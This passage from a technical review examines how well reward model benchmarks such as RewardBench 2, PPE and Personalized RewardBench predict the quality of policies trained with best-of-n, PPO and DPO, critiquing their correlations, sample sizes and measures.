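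Lai and colleagues therefore counted a choice as correct only if the reasons were right too. On HelpSteer3, this stricter score had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. On RewardBench 2 the figures were 0.92 and 0.38, and on PPE's human votes 0.96 and 0.22.

The published scores suggest that these correlations come from only seven reward models, and that RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy, and on PPE they are 0.92 and 0.65. The researchers also trained two of the remaining six models to give reasons that matched such references, and one of these two produced the best policy. Checking the reasons seems to improve predictions, but probably by less than the headline figures suggest.

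The stricter score is still based on pairs, so its success doesn't show whether preference learning should aim to find the best response or to rank them all. It is useful because it can detect a faulty criterion that happens to give the right answer on the test pairs but would fail on the responses a policy learns to write.

### Testing for one user's preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good by general standards but only one meets a particular user's wishes. Human annotators confirmed this. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the rejected responses average scores of at least 4.3 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's wishes. The best reward model chose correctly about 75% of the time. In the main test, the reward models saw neither the user's history nor a list of those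 wishes, so they could succeed only where personal wishes overlapped with general preferences.

One study used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO with a very small policy, and a larger language model judged whether the answers met each user's wishes. Benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. For two earlier sets of personalised comparisons, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

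Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but with six reward models a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to differ significantly from zero. Their scores on NDCG, which gives most weight to identifying the best reward models, are much higher, at 0.92 and 0.93. But the earlier datasets scored 0.66 to 0.70 on NDCG even though their rankings were almost unrelated to the results, so a high NDCG is weaker evidence than it seems.

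### What the correlations reveal about the three targets

The table lists the main results. Its correlations are Spearman for Wen and colleagues and for Ma and colleagues, and Pearson for the rest. It leaves out RMB, which shows its correlations only in a chart.

| Study | Measure | Use | Reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-1,280 | 10 | 0.75 |
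| Wen and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | PPO | 10 | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | DPO | 9 | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly top choice among four | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly top choice among four | PPO | 17 | 0.72, or −0.72 without the three trained on swapped labels |
| Lai and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 |
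| Lai and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy with correct reasons | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 |
| Ma and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | PPO | 6 | 0.37 |

The studies of top-choice and pairwise tests also differ in their prompts, responses, policies and reward models. Any of these could explain the gap in their results, so the 0.87 doesn't show that top-choice tests are better. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

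When researchers kept the measure but changed the data, its correlation with policy quality sometimes changed greatly. Pairwise accuracy on one set of pairs predicted the human ratings of the nine DPO policies well, but accuracy on another set correlated negatively with those ratings. Accuracy on coding prompts predicted best-of-n results on coding three times as well as it predicted results on mathematics.

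When researchers kept the data and changed the measure, the differences were smaller and didn't all favor the same measure. In RMB, a top-choice test predicted selection among five responses better than a pairwise test did. Pairwise accuracy predicted the results of DPO better than best-of-k measures did. In the experiment with swapped labels, measures of the top choice and of the whole order did equally well at predicting the results of both best-of-n and PPO. A developer is therefore likely to gain more from test prompts that resemble the intended use, and from a reward model that suits the policy, than from switching between top-1 and pairwise accuracy.

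Calibrated utilities have been tested least adequately. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether accurate gaps between them are useful. The Ties category, which does check gaps, correlated relatively weakly with best-of-16 results, but that would be likely even if accurate gaps were essential for reinforcement learning. A proper test would be to train policies with reward models that order responses equally well but space them differently. In one such test, Razin and colleagues shrank a perfect reward model's scores on half the prompts, and training slowed down. This shows that spacing can matter, but not which measure of spacing would predict the quality of a policy.
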